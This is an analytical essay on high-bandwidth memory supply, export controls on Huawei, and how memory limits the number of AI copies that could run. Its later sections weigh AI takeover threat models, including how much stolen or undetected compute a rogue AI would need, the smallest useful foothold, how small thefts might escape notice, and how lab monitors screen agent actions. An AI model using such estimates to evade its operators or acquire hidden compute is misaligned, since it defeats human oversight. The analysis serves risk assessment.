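Memory's share has probably risen, but by an uncertain amount. If only the cost of memory varies, Epoch AI estimates the share at 48 to 56% in early 2024 and 60 to 67% in late 2025. If every component's cost varies in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42 to 62% and 54 to 73%, which overlap.

HBM's growing cost share is weak evidence of scarcity because it mostly reflects more memory per chip rather than higher prices. The average price of HBM rose from about $13 per gigabyte in 2024 to $14 in 2025, while designers moved to chips with more memory, such as Nvidia's B300, which has 288 GB compared with 141 GB in the H200.

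At Samsung's price of $12 per gigabyte, a B300's memory costs about $3,500, and the chip sells for roughly $40,000. Doubling the price of HBM would raise the chip's cost by less than a tenth of its selling price. Nvidia could pay that and still make a large profit, so the supply of HBM probably limited its output in 2025 more than the price did.

### Memory per unit of arithmetic

Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022 had reached 70 million TB per second by early 2026, growing 4.1-fold a year (90% interval 4.0 to 4.5). Total computing capacity grew more slowly, by 3.4-fold a year in Epoch AI's serving estimates and 3.3-fold in its chip sales data. Bandwidth per unit of arithmetic therefore rose by 20 to 25% a year, reversing the trend that Ma and Patterson found for the decade to 2022.

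Part of the increase came from Nvidia's switch from the H100 to the H200, which has more bandwidth but counts as the same amount of computing power. Nvidia reports the two chips' sales together, so Epoch AI estimated the timing of the switch from six public clues, including statements by Nvidia's chief executive and reports of H200 inventory.

Epoch AI calls total bandwidth a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models. Total bandwidth limits decode throughput, but it doesn't determine how many sessions fit in memory. At 30% of its rated 70 million TB per second, the world's bandwidth could read 0.6 EB of memory 35 times a second. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 held 2 to 3.2 EB. If every session needed 35 tokens per second, produced one at a time, this bandwidth could keep only 19 to 30% of that memory busy.

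The four designers' HBM purchases are a better guide to memory capacity than either growth rate, because neither rate measures it. Those purchases grew 2.6-fold in dollars in 2025, or about 2.4-fold in bytes after adjusting for the higher price. The world's newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold that year, so memory per unit of arithmetic in new chips fell by about a tenth. That drop is small enough that it could be an error in the estimates.

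World HBM output grew only about 1.8-fold, so the designers kept the ratio of memory to arithmetic almost steady by taking HBM from other buyers. By the end of 2025 they were already using 97% of world output, which leaves almost no more to take. New computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while HBM output grows by about 65% in 2026 on the middle path. If both rates hold, new chips will have about a third less memory per unit of arithmetic in 2026 than in 2025.

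A forecast in Epoch AI's analysis of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's in 2026, and Epoch AI expects them to do 9 times as much in 2028. If Huawei's arithmetic per gigabyte stays the same, Nvidia's will rise about 1.8-fold a year. If Huawei adds memory faster than arithmetic, Nvidia's will rise more slowly.

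On the late-2025 racks, a server that recomputed every input would run out of memory first only if its sessions spent less than 8% of the time generating at 128,000 tokens, or 21% at 8,000 tokens. With 3.3 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte and enough bandwidth to match, those thresholds would rise to about 27% and 70%. A long shortage of HBM could therefore lead to chips whose memory capacity limits the number of sessions.

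Nvidia's designs give mixed evidence on how much memory operators need on each chip. The B300 has 50% more HBM than the B200, and Nvidia increased B300 production while HBM was scarce. The same HBM could have equipped 50% more B200s, if Nvidia had the packaging and logic for them. This suggests customers valued the extra capacity highly, though it also helps with training. But Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory on its 2027 flagship because of cost and limited supply. At 2026 prices, Nvidia seems to prefer making more chips over fitting more memory on each one.

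Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first figure uses an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from memory capacity or which component limited the supply of chips.

### Huawei and the export controls

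Huawei is the clearest case of HBM limiting the number of chips. In December 2024, the US restricted sales of HBM to China, and Chinese companies bought heavily before the rules took effect. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025). Their firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks, according to The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory*. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in the month before the restrictions began.

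If those 7 million stacks held 16 GB each, they contained 0.11 EB, or about 8% of the world's HBM output for 2024. They were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, which is half to two-thirds of the HBM that Epoch AI could not assign to the four US designers in the last quarter of 2024. The unassigned share then fell from 36% to 15% in one quarter. The controls redirected HBM from Chinese buyers to American ones without noticeably reducing world production over the year.

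Huawei kept producing by using its stockpile and other kinds of memory. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of its Ascend processors in 2026:

| Processor | Units | Source of memory | Memory per processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Non-HBM memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT | 128 GB |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 128 GB |
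| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 96 GB |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 96 GB |

Only 16% of the processors use HBM made in China, although the split between sources is uncertain. The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans. Epoch AI assumes the 96 GB version of the 950DT, which Huawei also sells with 144 GB.

Huawei's 950PR, which does not use HBM, holds as many bytes as the 910C but has half the bandwidth, at 1.6 TB per second. Reading its whole memory once takes 80 milliseconds, so a 950PR with full memory could give each session at most about 12 tokens per second. Huawei therefore designed it for prefill, which needs less bandwidth, and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decode.

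Huawei's 1.5 million processors would have about 0.18 EB of memory in total. The 5.9 million chips Nvidia is expected to produce would have about 1.7 EB, at 288 GB each. Huawei would therefore produce about 11% as much memory as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power. Its chips could hold a larger share of the world's sessions than they could run, especially because half of their memory is slow.

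SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to last until the end of 2025, while Epoch AI expects Huawei to use the last of it in 2026. Production would then depend on Chinese HBM and smuggling. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, compared with the 250,000 that Samsung plans for the end of 2026.

By Epoch AI's median estimates, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese makers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power shrinks only from nearly 200-fold to 100-fold, because its chips do more and more arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM. By 2028, weaker chips limit Huawei more than they do today. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese makers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11%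 of Nvidia's computing power.

These forecasts depend on guesses about CXMT's manufacturing losses and Huawei's share of its output. Other Chinese chip designers want the same HBM, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share falls from 75% to 65% by 2028. Only very large errors in these guesses would change the conclusion for 2026, since HBM made in China supports so few chips.

### The tightest input in late 2026

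In May 2026, Epoch AI expected HBM to remain the bottleneck through 2027 and logic wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. Memory makers have since become more pessimistic. Micron's chief executive said supply would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese maker of memory modules, expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027 and sees little chance of supply matching demand before late 2028, according to Herbst's *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (2026).

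Like SK Hynix, both companies benefit when customers fear a shortage, and Team Group sells mostly ordinary memory. Reports also differ on how much SK Hynix has already sold. CNews reports that the company has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029 and that HBM demand is about twice the supply. According to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, the company's long-term agreements cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Both reports could be true if SK Hynix has promised the rest under shorter or looser commitments.

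Nvidia's decision to reduce the memory on its 2027 flagship is better evidence, because its customers want that memory. If packaging or logic were the scarcest input, Nvidia would have good reason to put as much HBM as possible into each package. The cut suggests that HBM is the scarcest, though higher HBM prices could also explain some of it.

Packaging could become nearly as tight again. Analysts expect TSMC's packaging capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At the middle of that range, its average capacity in 2026 would be about 58% higher than in 2025, while HBM output grows by 65%. If the four designers' packaging needs grew as fast as HBM output, they would use about 91% of capacity, up from 87% in 2025, or about 96% at the low end of the range. The 91% and 96% estimates assume that chips need the same packaging area per gigabyte of HBM as in 2025.

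Logic wafers will also be harder to get as AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin. In 2025, the four designers used about 380,000 advanced wafers of all types, while the world supply of 3-nanometre wafers was about 1.4 million. If all their chips had needed 3-nanometre wafers, they would have taken 27% of that supply, rather than 10% of all advanced wafers. They could still outbid phone makers, but each further increase in their orders would take a larger share of those customers' supply.

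Chip sales in 2026 don't show which input is in shortest supply. Broadcom's shipments of the AI processors it helps Google design grew by about 65% in the third quarter, to roughly 800,000. A large buyer can still expand quickly during an HBM shortage, though this may leave less for other buyers. Growth in new computing capacity has slowed from roughly 6-fold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold. Epoch AI finds signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They could also reflect a gap between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet reported any Rubin sales for the quarter that ended in July.

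Power is harder to assess, because Epoch AI's component data cover chips but not the data centres that house them. TSMC could still finish chips during a power shortage, but some would sit unused, which would reduce the number of running sessions without reducing the amount of HBM in the world. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, so a lack of power had not stopped one of the largest buyers from growing by then. This is weak evidence about smaller companies, or about late 2026, when many more chips need connections to the grid.

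## Arguments about AI populations and what the ceiling does to them

Writers on AI risk have estimated how many copies of a human-level AI could run as soon as someone builds one. They usually divide the available computing power by the amount one copy needs, ignoring memory. Accounting for memory sharply reduces some of their estimates but still leaves room for millions of sessions.

### Counting copies from computing power

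A training run needs far more computing power than one running copy of the finished model, so the cluster that trained a model can run many copies of it. devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, calculates how many:

copies = processors × tokens per second per processor ÷ tokens per second per copy.

Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 24,000 H100s. In a post on the web forum LessWrong, devrandom assumes that an H100 can produce 2,000 tokens per second with that model and that each copy needs 40. Each H100 would then run 50 copies, and the whole cluster would run about 1.2 million.

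devrandom assumes that the same ratio would hold for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. One commenter gave a reason to expect this. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on the same data, costs about ten times as much to train and ten times as much to run, so the number of copies stays the same. Developers usually train larger models on more data, which would raise it. devrandom concludes that about a million AGIs could start work as soon as training ended, and that by cooperating they might form a "collective superintelligence".

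"Overhang" has more than one meaning. devrandom uses it for hardware that already exists when the software to run powerful AI arrives. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* defines it as a situation in which new algorithms use existing hardware far more efficiently than old ones did. Either kind could cause a sudden jump in the number of AIs. A comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group, describes the jump as one in which nobody has a capability at first, and then anyone with the model's weights can run many copies.

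The result depends heavily on the assumed number of tokens per second. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 needed about 560 billion operations per token. Nvidia rates its A100 processor at 312 trillion operations per second, which would give about 560 tokens per second. But GPT-4 also used about 280 billion weights for each token, or 560 GB at 16 bits. An A100 can read only 2,000 GB per second, enough for fewer than four tokens if it serves one session at a time. SemiAnalysis' estimate of GPT-4's serving cost implies about 57 tokens per second per processor, assuming a rent of $1 an hour. Dividing the A100's rated speed by operations per token would therefore have given about ten times too many copies.

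devrandom's 2,000 tokens per second is a throughput figure for a working server, so it avoids this error. But the memory still has to hold 50 sessions per processor. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, and Llama 3 70B's weights take up 140 GB at 16 bits. Dividing the remaining 500 GB among 400 sessions gives each one 1.25 GB, enough for about 3,800 tokens of context. With 128,000 tokens, each session needs about 42 GB, so a server could hold 11 of them and the whole cluster about 33,000. Memory would cut the estimate by a factor of 36.

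Newer designs undo most of that cut. With 24,000 B300 processors in GB300 racks, the cluster could hold about 1.5 million sessions of 128,000 tokens for a model the size of Kimi K2.6. About 260,000 of them could generate at once at 35 tokens per second, or about a million with speculative decoding that produces three tokens per step. devrandom's figure of a million is therefore reasonable for a cluster of that size in 2026, although it was much too high for long sessions of Llama 3.

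Some forecasts count workers instead of copies. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's 2026 scenario, in which AI does most of the work while people set its direction, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives only the higher number. If one session did the work of one person, 100,000 sessions of a Kimi-sized model would fit in 23 GB300 racks, but having them all generate at once would take about 127. The racks sold by the end of 2025 could have run about 380 such companies with every session generating continuously. Memory would therefore limit how many companies could work this way, but it would not prevent one company from doing so.

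### The objection from memory

A commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* objected that memory already limits the number of copies more than arithmetic does. The commenter thought AGI would probably need a model with about 100 trillion weights, roughly the scale of a brain. Even if each session's cache were only 1% of that size, a million sessions would need on the order of 10 million processors.

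The arithmetic is right if each number takes one byte. One per cent of 100 trillion numbers is a trillion, or 1 TB per session, so a million sessions need 1 EB. That would fill 12.5 million H100s at 80 GB each, or about an eighth of the 8 EB of HBM in service at the end of 2026 on the middle path. Taken at face value, the objection means a million copies would be very expensive, but it does not rule them out.

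The 1% is harder to defend. Published designs suggest that the ratio of cache to weights falls as models grow:

| Model | Weights | Cache for 128,000 tokens | Cache as a share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 140 GB | 41.9 GB | 30% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 500 GB | 4.5 GB | 0.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 3.4 GB | 0.2% |
| Hypothetical 10-trillion-weight model | 5,000 GB | 9 GB | 0.2% |
| The commenter's 100-trillion-weight model | 100,000 GB | 1,000 GB at any length | 1% |

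The ratio falls because developers can add experts without enlarging the cache. At the 70 KB per token assumed for the 10-trillion-weight model, a 1 TB cache would hold about 14 million tokens.

Suppose instead that a 100-trillion-weight model stores its weights at 4 bits and that each session holds 128,000 tokens of context at 140 KB per token. Three linked GB300 racks could hold one copy of the model and about 670 sessions, so a million sessions would need about 0.09 EB, less than a tenth of the commenter's figure. The model would be slow, because at 30% of rated bandwidth the three racks would need about a tenth of a second to read the weights for each step.

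The commenter might answer that AGI needs a much longer memory than 128,000 tokens. The commenter estimated that people think at about 9 tokens per second, or roughly a million tokens in a working week, which makes fourteen million tokens about three months of experience on a job. The commenter argued that models lagged behind experts because they could not keep that much job-specific knowledge. A figure of 1 TB per session is a fair guess if AGI must keep months of unabridged experience in its cache, but far too high if it can work from summaries and look up the rest, as current agents do. Condensing the text did no harm in Moonshot AI's test of K3, which is some evidence that summaries are enough, but that test covered web searches and not months of work.

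The commenter also argued that transformers, the type of model that uses attention, waste most of a processor's arithmetic capacity when they generate text. If the processor can do 1,000 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and caches fill a tenth of its memory, the processor uses at most 1% of that capacity. Another commenter replied that developers charged only three to five times as much for output as for input, so the waste could not be that large. The first commenter answered that prices are averages over many customers, most of whom send short requests.

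Newer model designs have weakened the claim about waste. The 1% figure assumes roughly one operation per cached byte, but latent attention does hundreds. Long inputs were also expensive in 2024. By the commenter's figures, filling GPT-4 Turbo's 128,000-token window cost about $1.25 per request, compared with $0.03 for 1,000 tokens of output. Servers now read most of a coding agent's input from a cache.

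### Scarce memory as an obstacle to takeover

The memory objection can be extended to argue that an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of society against people's wishes, is harder than it looks. On this argument, a takeover would need a great many capable copies working at once, and each copy needs HBM. HBM output is nearly fixed within a year because new fabs take years to build, so an AI that improved its own software overnight would still have to wait for more memory.

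The argument is sound on fabs, and a chip shortage could slow AI more generally. The Decoder reports that Anthropic lists energy and chip bottlenecks among the things that could stall progress, but considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. The argument is weaker on how many copies a takeover needs and on whether software can raise the number that fit in memory.

### Whether millions are enough

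After deductions for research, installation and other uses, the world's HBM could hold roughly 190 to 480 million sessions of 128,000 tokens at the end of 2026, depending on the model. That limit may be too high to constrain AI populations. A million sessions of the 10-trillion-weight model would fill about 570 GB300 racks, or 0.15% of the HBM in service.

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time that August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Nobody outside the company knows how large the model is or how long the sessions are. If each session held 128,000 tokens, 30,000 sessions would fit in 7 racks for a Kimi-sized model or 18 racks for a model with 10 trillion weights. Either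 is less than 0.01% of the world's HBM.

Those agents seem to spend most of their time waiting. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one every 80 seconds for each of 30,000 agents. If a decision is one model call of about 214 tokens, the median in the developers' logs, an agent writing 61 tokens per second would spend less than 5% of its time generating text. This estimate is rough because "decision" may mean something else and long calls raise the average above the median. If it is right, an operator that kept every cache in HBM would run out of memory before bandwidth, though 30,000 agents would exhaust neither.

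METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, offers some evidence of what agents on this scale achieve. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI and rules out faster growth in training compute, but human researchers still direct the work. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

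Sceptics of devrandom's argument reply that numbers alone do not give power. One commenter noted that the world already has more than 8 billion people, so a few million AGIs would have to be much more effective than the same number of humans. Another pointed out that 100,000 instances of GPT-4 working together had not matched a much more capable model, and expected groups of AIs to behave like human organisations, which do more work than one person without being much smarter. Identical copies may also share the same blind spots.

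devrandom's answer was that identical copies can all receive the same training update at once, which no human organisation can do. METR's findings suggest that AI labour now counts for a lot in at least one field. They say much less about politics, manufacturing or war, where progress depends on things other than reasoning. The ceiling rules out, for now, an AI workforce as large as humanity that keeps long contexts in HBM. It does not rule out one the size of a large company or a small country.

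### Fewer, faster copies

The speed of each copy might matter more than the number of copies, because some tasks have steps that must happen in order, and extra copies do not help with those. devrandom cites an accelerator from the chip company Groq that ran a single copy of a 70-billion-weight model at 300 tokens per second, 7.5 times the speed assumed in the count of 1.2 million.

Researchers disagree about how much faster each worker must become to double the overall pace of AI progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses about 5 times, and says that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about 8. Anthropic's estimate was ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which Redwood takes to mean about 40.

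The METR study gives a partial check on these estimates. Anthropic employees who used its best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, while progress roughly doubled. That is closer to the two lower estimates than to 40. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and being more productive is not the same as working faster.

The main counterargument is that fast copies use a lot of memory bandwidth. At 35 tokens per second and three tokens per step, a GB300 rack can run about 3,000 sessions of a Kimi-sized model with 128,000 tokens each. At 350 tokens per second, each step can last only 8.6 milliseconds. A fixed delay takes 5 milliseconds and reading the weights takes about 3, which leaves time to read the caches of about 26 sessions. Making the copies ten times as fast therefore cuts their number by a factor of more than 100 and the rack's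 total output by about 90%.

An AI could accept that loss to run a few very fast copies, and memory capacity would then hardly matter. Groq's accelerator uses no HBM because it keeps the weights in on-chip memory. The HBM ceiling therefore limits large populations much more than small, fast ones.

### Smaller, specialised and more efficient models

An AI might not need its largest model for every task. But when many sessions share a replica, a smaller model does not necessarily make room for more sessions, because it may need more cache for each one. Qwen3-32B, for example, needs more cache per session than Kimi K2.6. Small models help most where there is too little memory for a large one. Many less capable copies may still fail at a task that one strong model could do.

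Commenters in the same thread disagreed about specialisation. One expected models trained for particular subjects to beat identical copies of a general model, though specialising would give up the advantage of sharing every update. Another replied that each family of specialists could still share updates within itself. Sharing weights within families also takes much less memory than giving every session its own. A million sessions of a Kimi-sized model, with 128,000 tokens each, need 4.5 million GB of cache. Separate weights for every session would add 500 million GB, or 0.5 EB, while 1,000 specialised versions with 1,000 sessions each would add only 500,000 GB, or 11% of the cache.

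AI copies could also make themselves more efficient. One commenter expected a million AGIs to find efficiency improvements within a week. Storing caches at 4 bits instead of 8 would nearly double the number of long sessions in a full rack, with no new memory. This algorithmic overhang is a serious problem for anyone relying on the ceiling as a safeguard. Larger gains would be slower, because switching to a more compact attention design usually requires retraining the model, and aggressive compression reduces quality.

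### Memory an AI could use without permission

Every HBM stack in service belongs to someone, so an AI acting against its operators could use only the memory it could steal, rent or reach undetected. The world total is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Cloud companies and their customers control much of the computing power outside the leading AI companies, and some of them may monitor it less closely.

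The smallest useful foothold depends on how much memory the weights take up. A 10-trillion-weight model at 4 bits needs at least 18 B300 processors, which would cost about $700,000. Adding 1,000 sessions of 128,000 tokens each raises the total to 49 processors, still less than one rack. A million sessions would take about 41,000 processors, which would be much harder to hide.

Scarcity helps the defenders a little. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so operators have strong reasons to keep processors busy and to notice when capacity goes missing. This protects more against large thefts of computing power than small ones, since a few dozen processors are a negligible share of a fleet of millions.

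An AI may also not need to take memory, because its operators have already given it some. Anthropic's 30,000 agents run with permission, and what they do matters more than how much HBM they occupy. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that a monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, and that it blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. Mint adds that a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a human.
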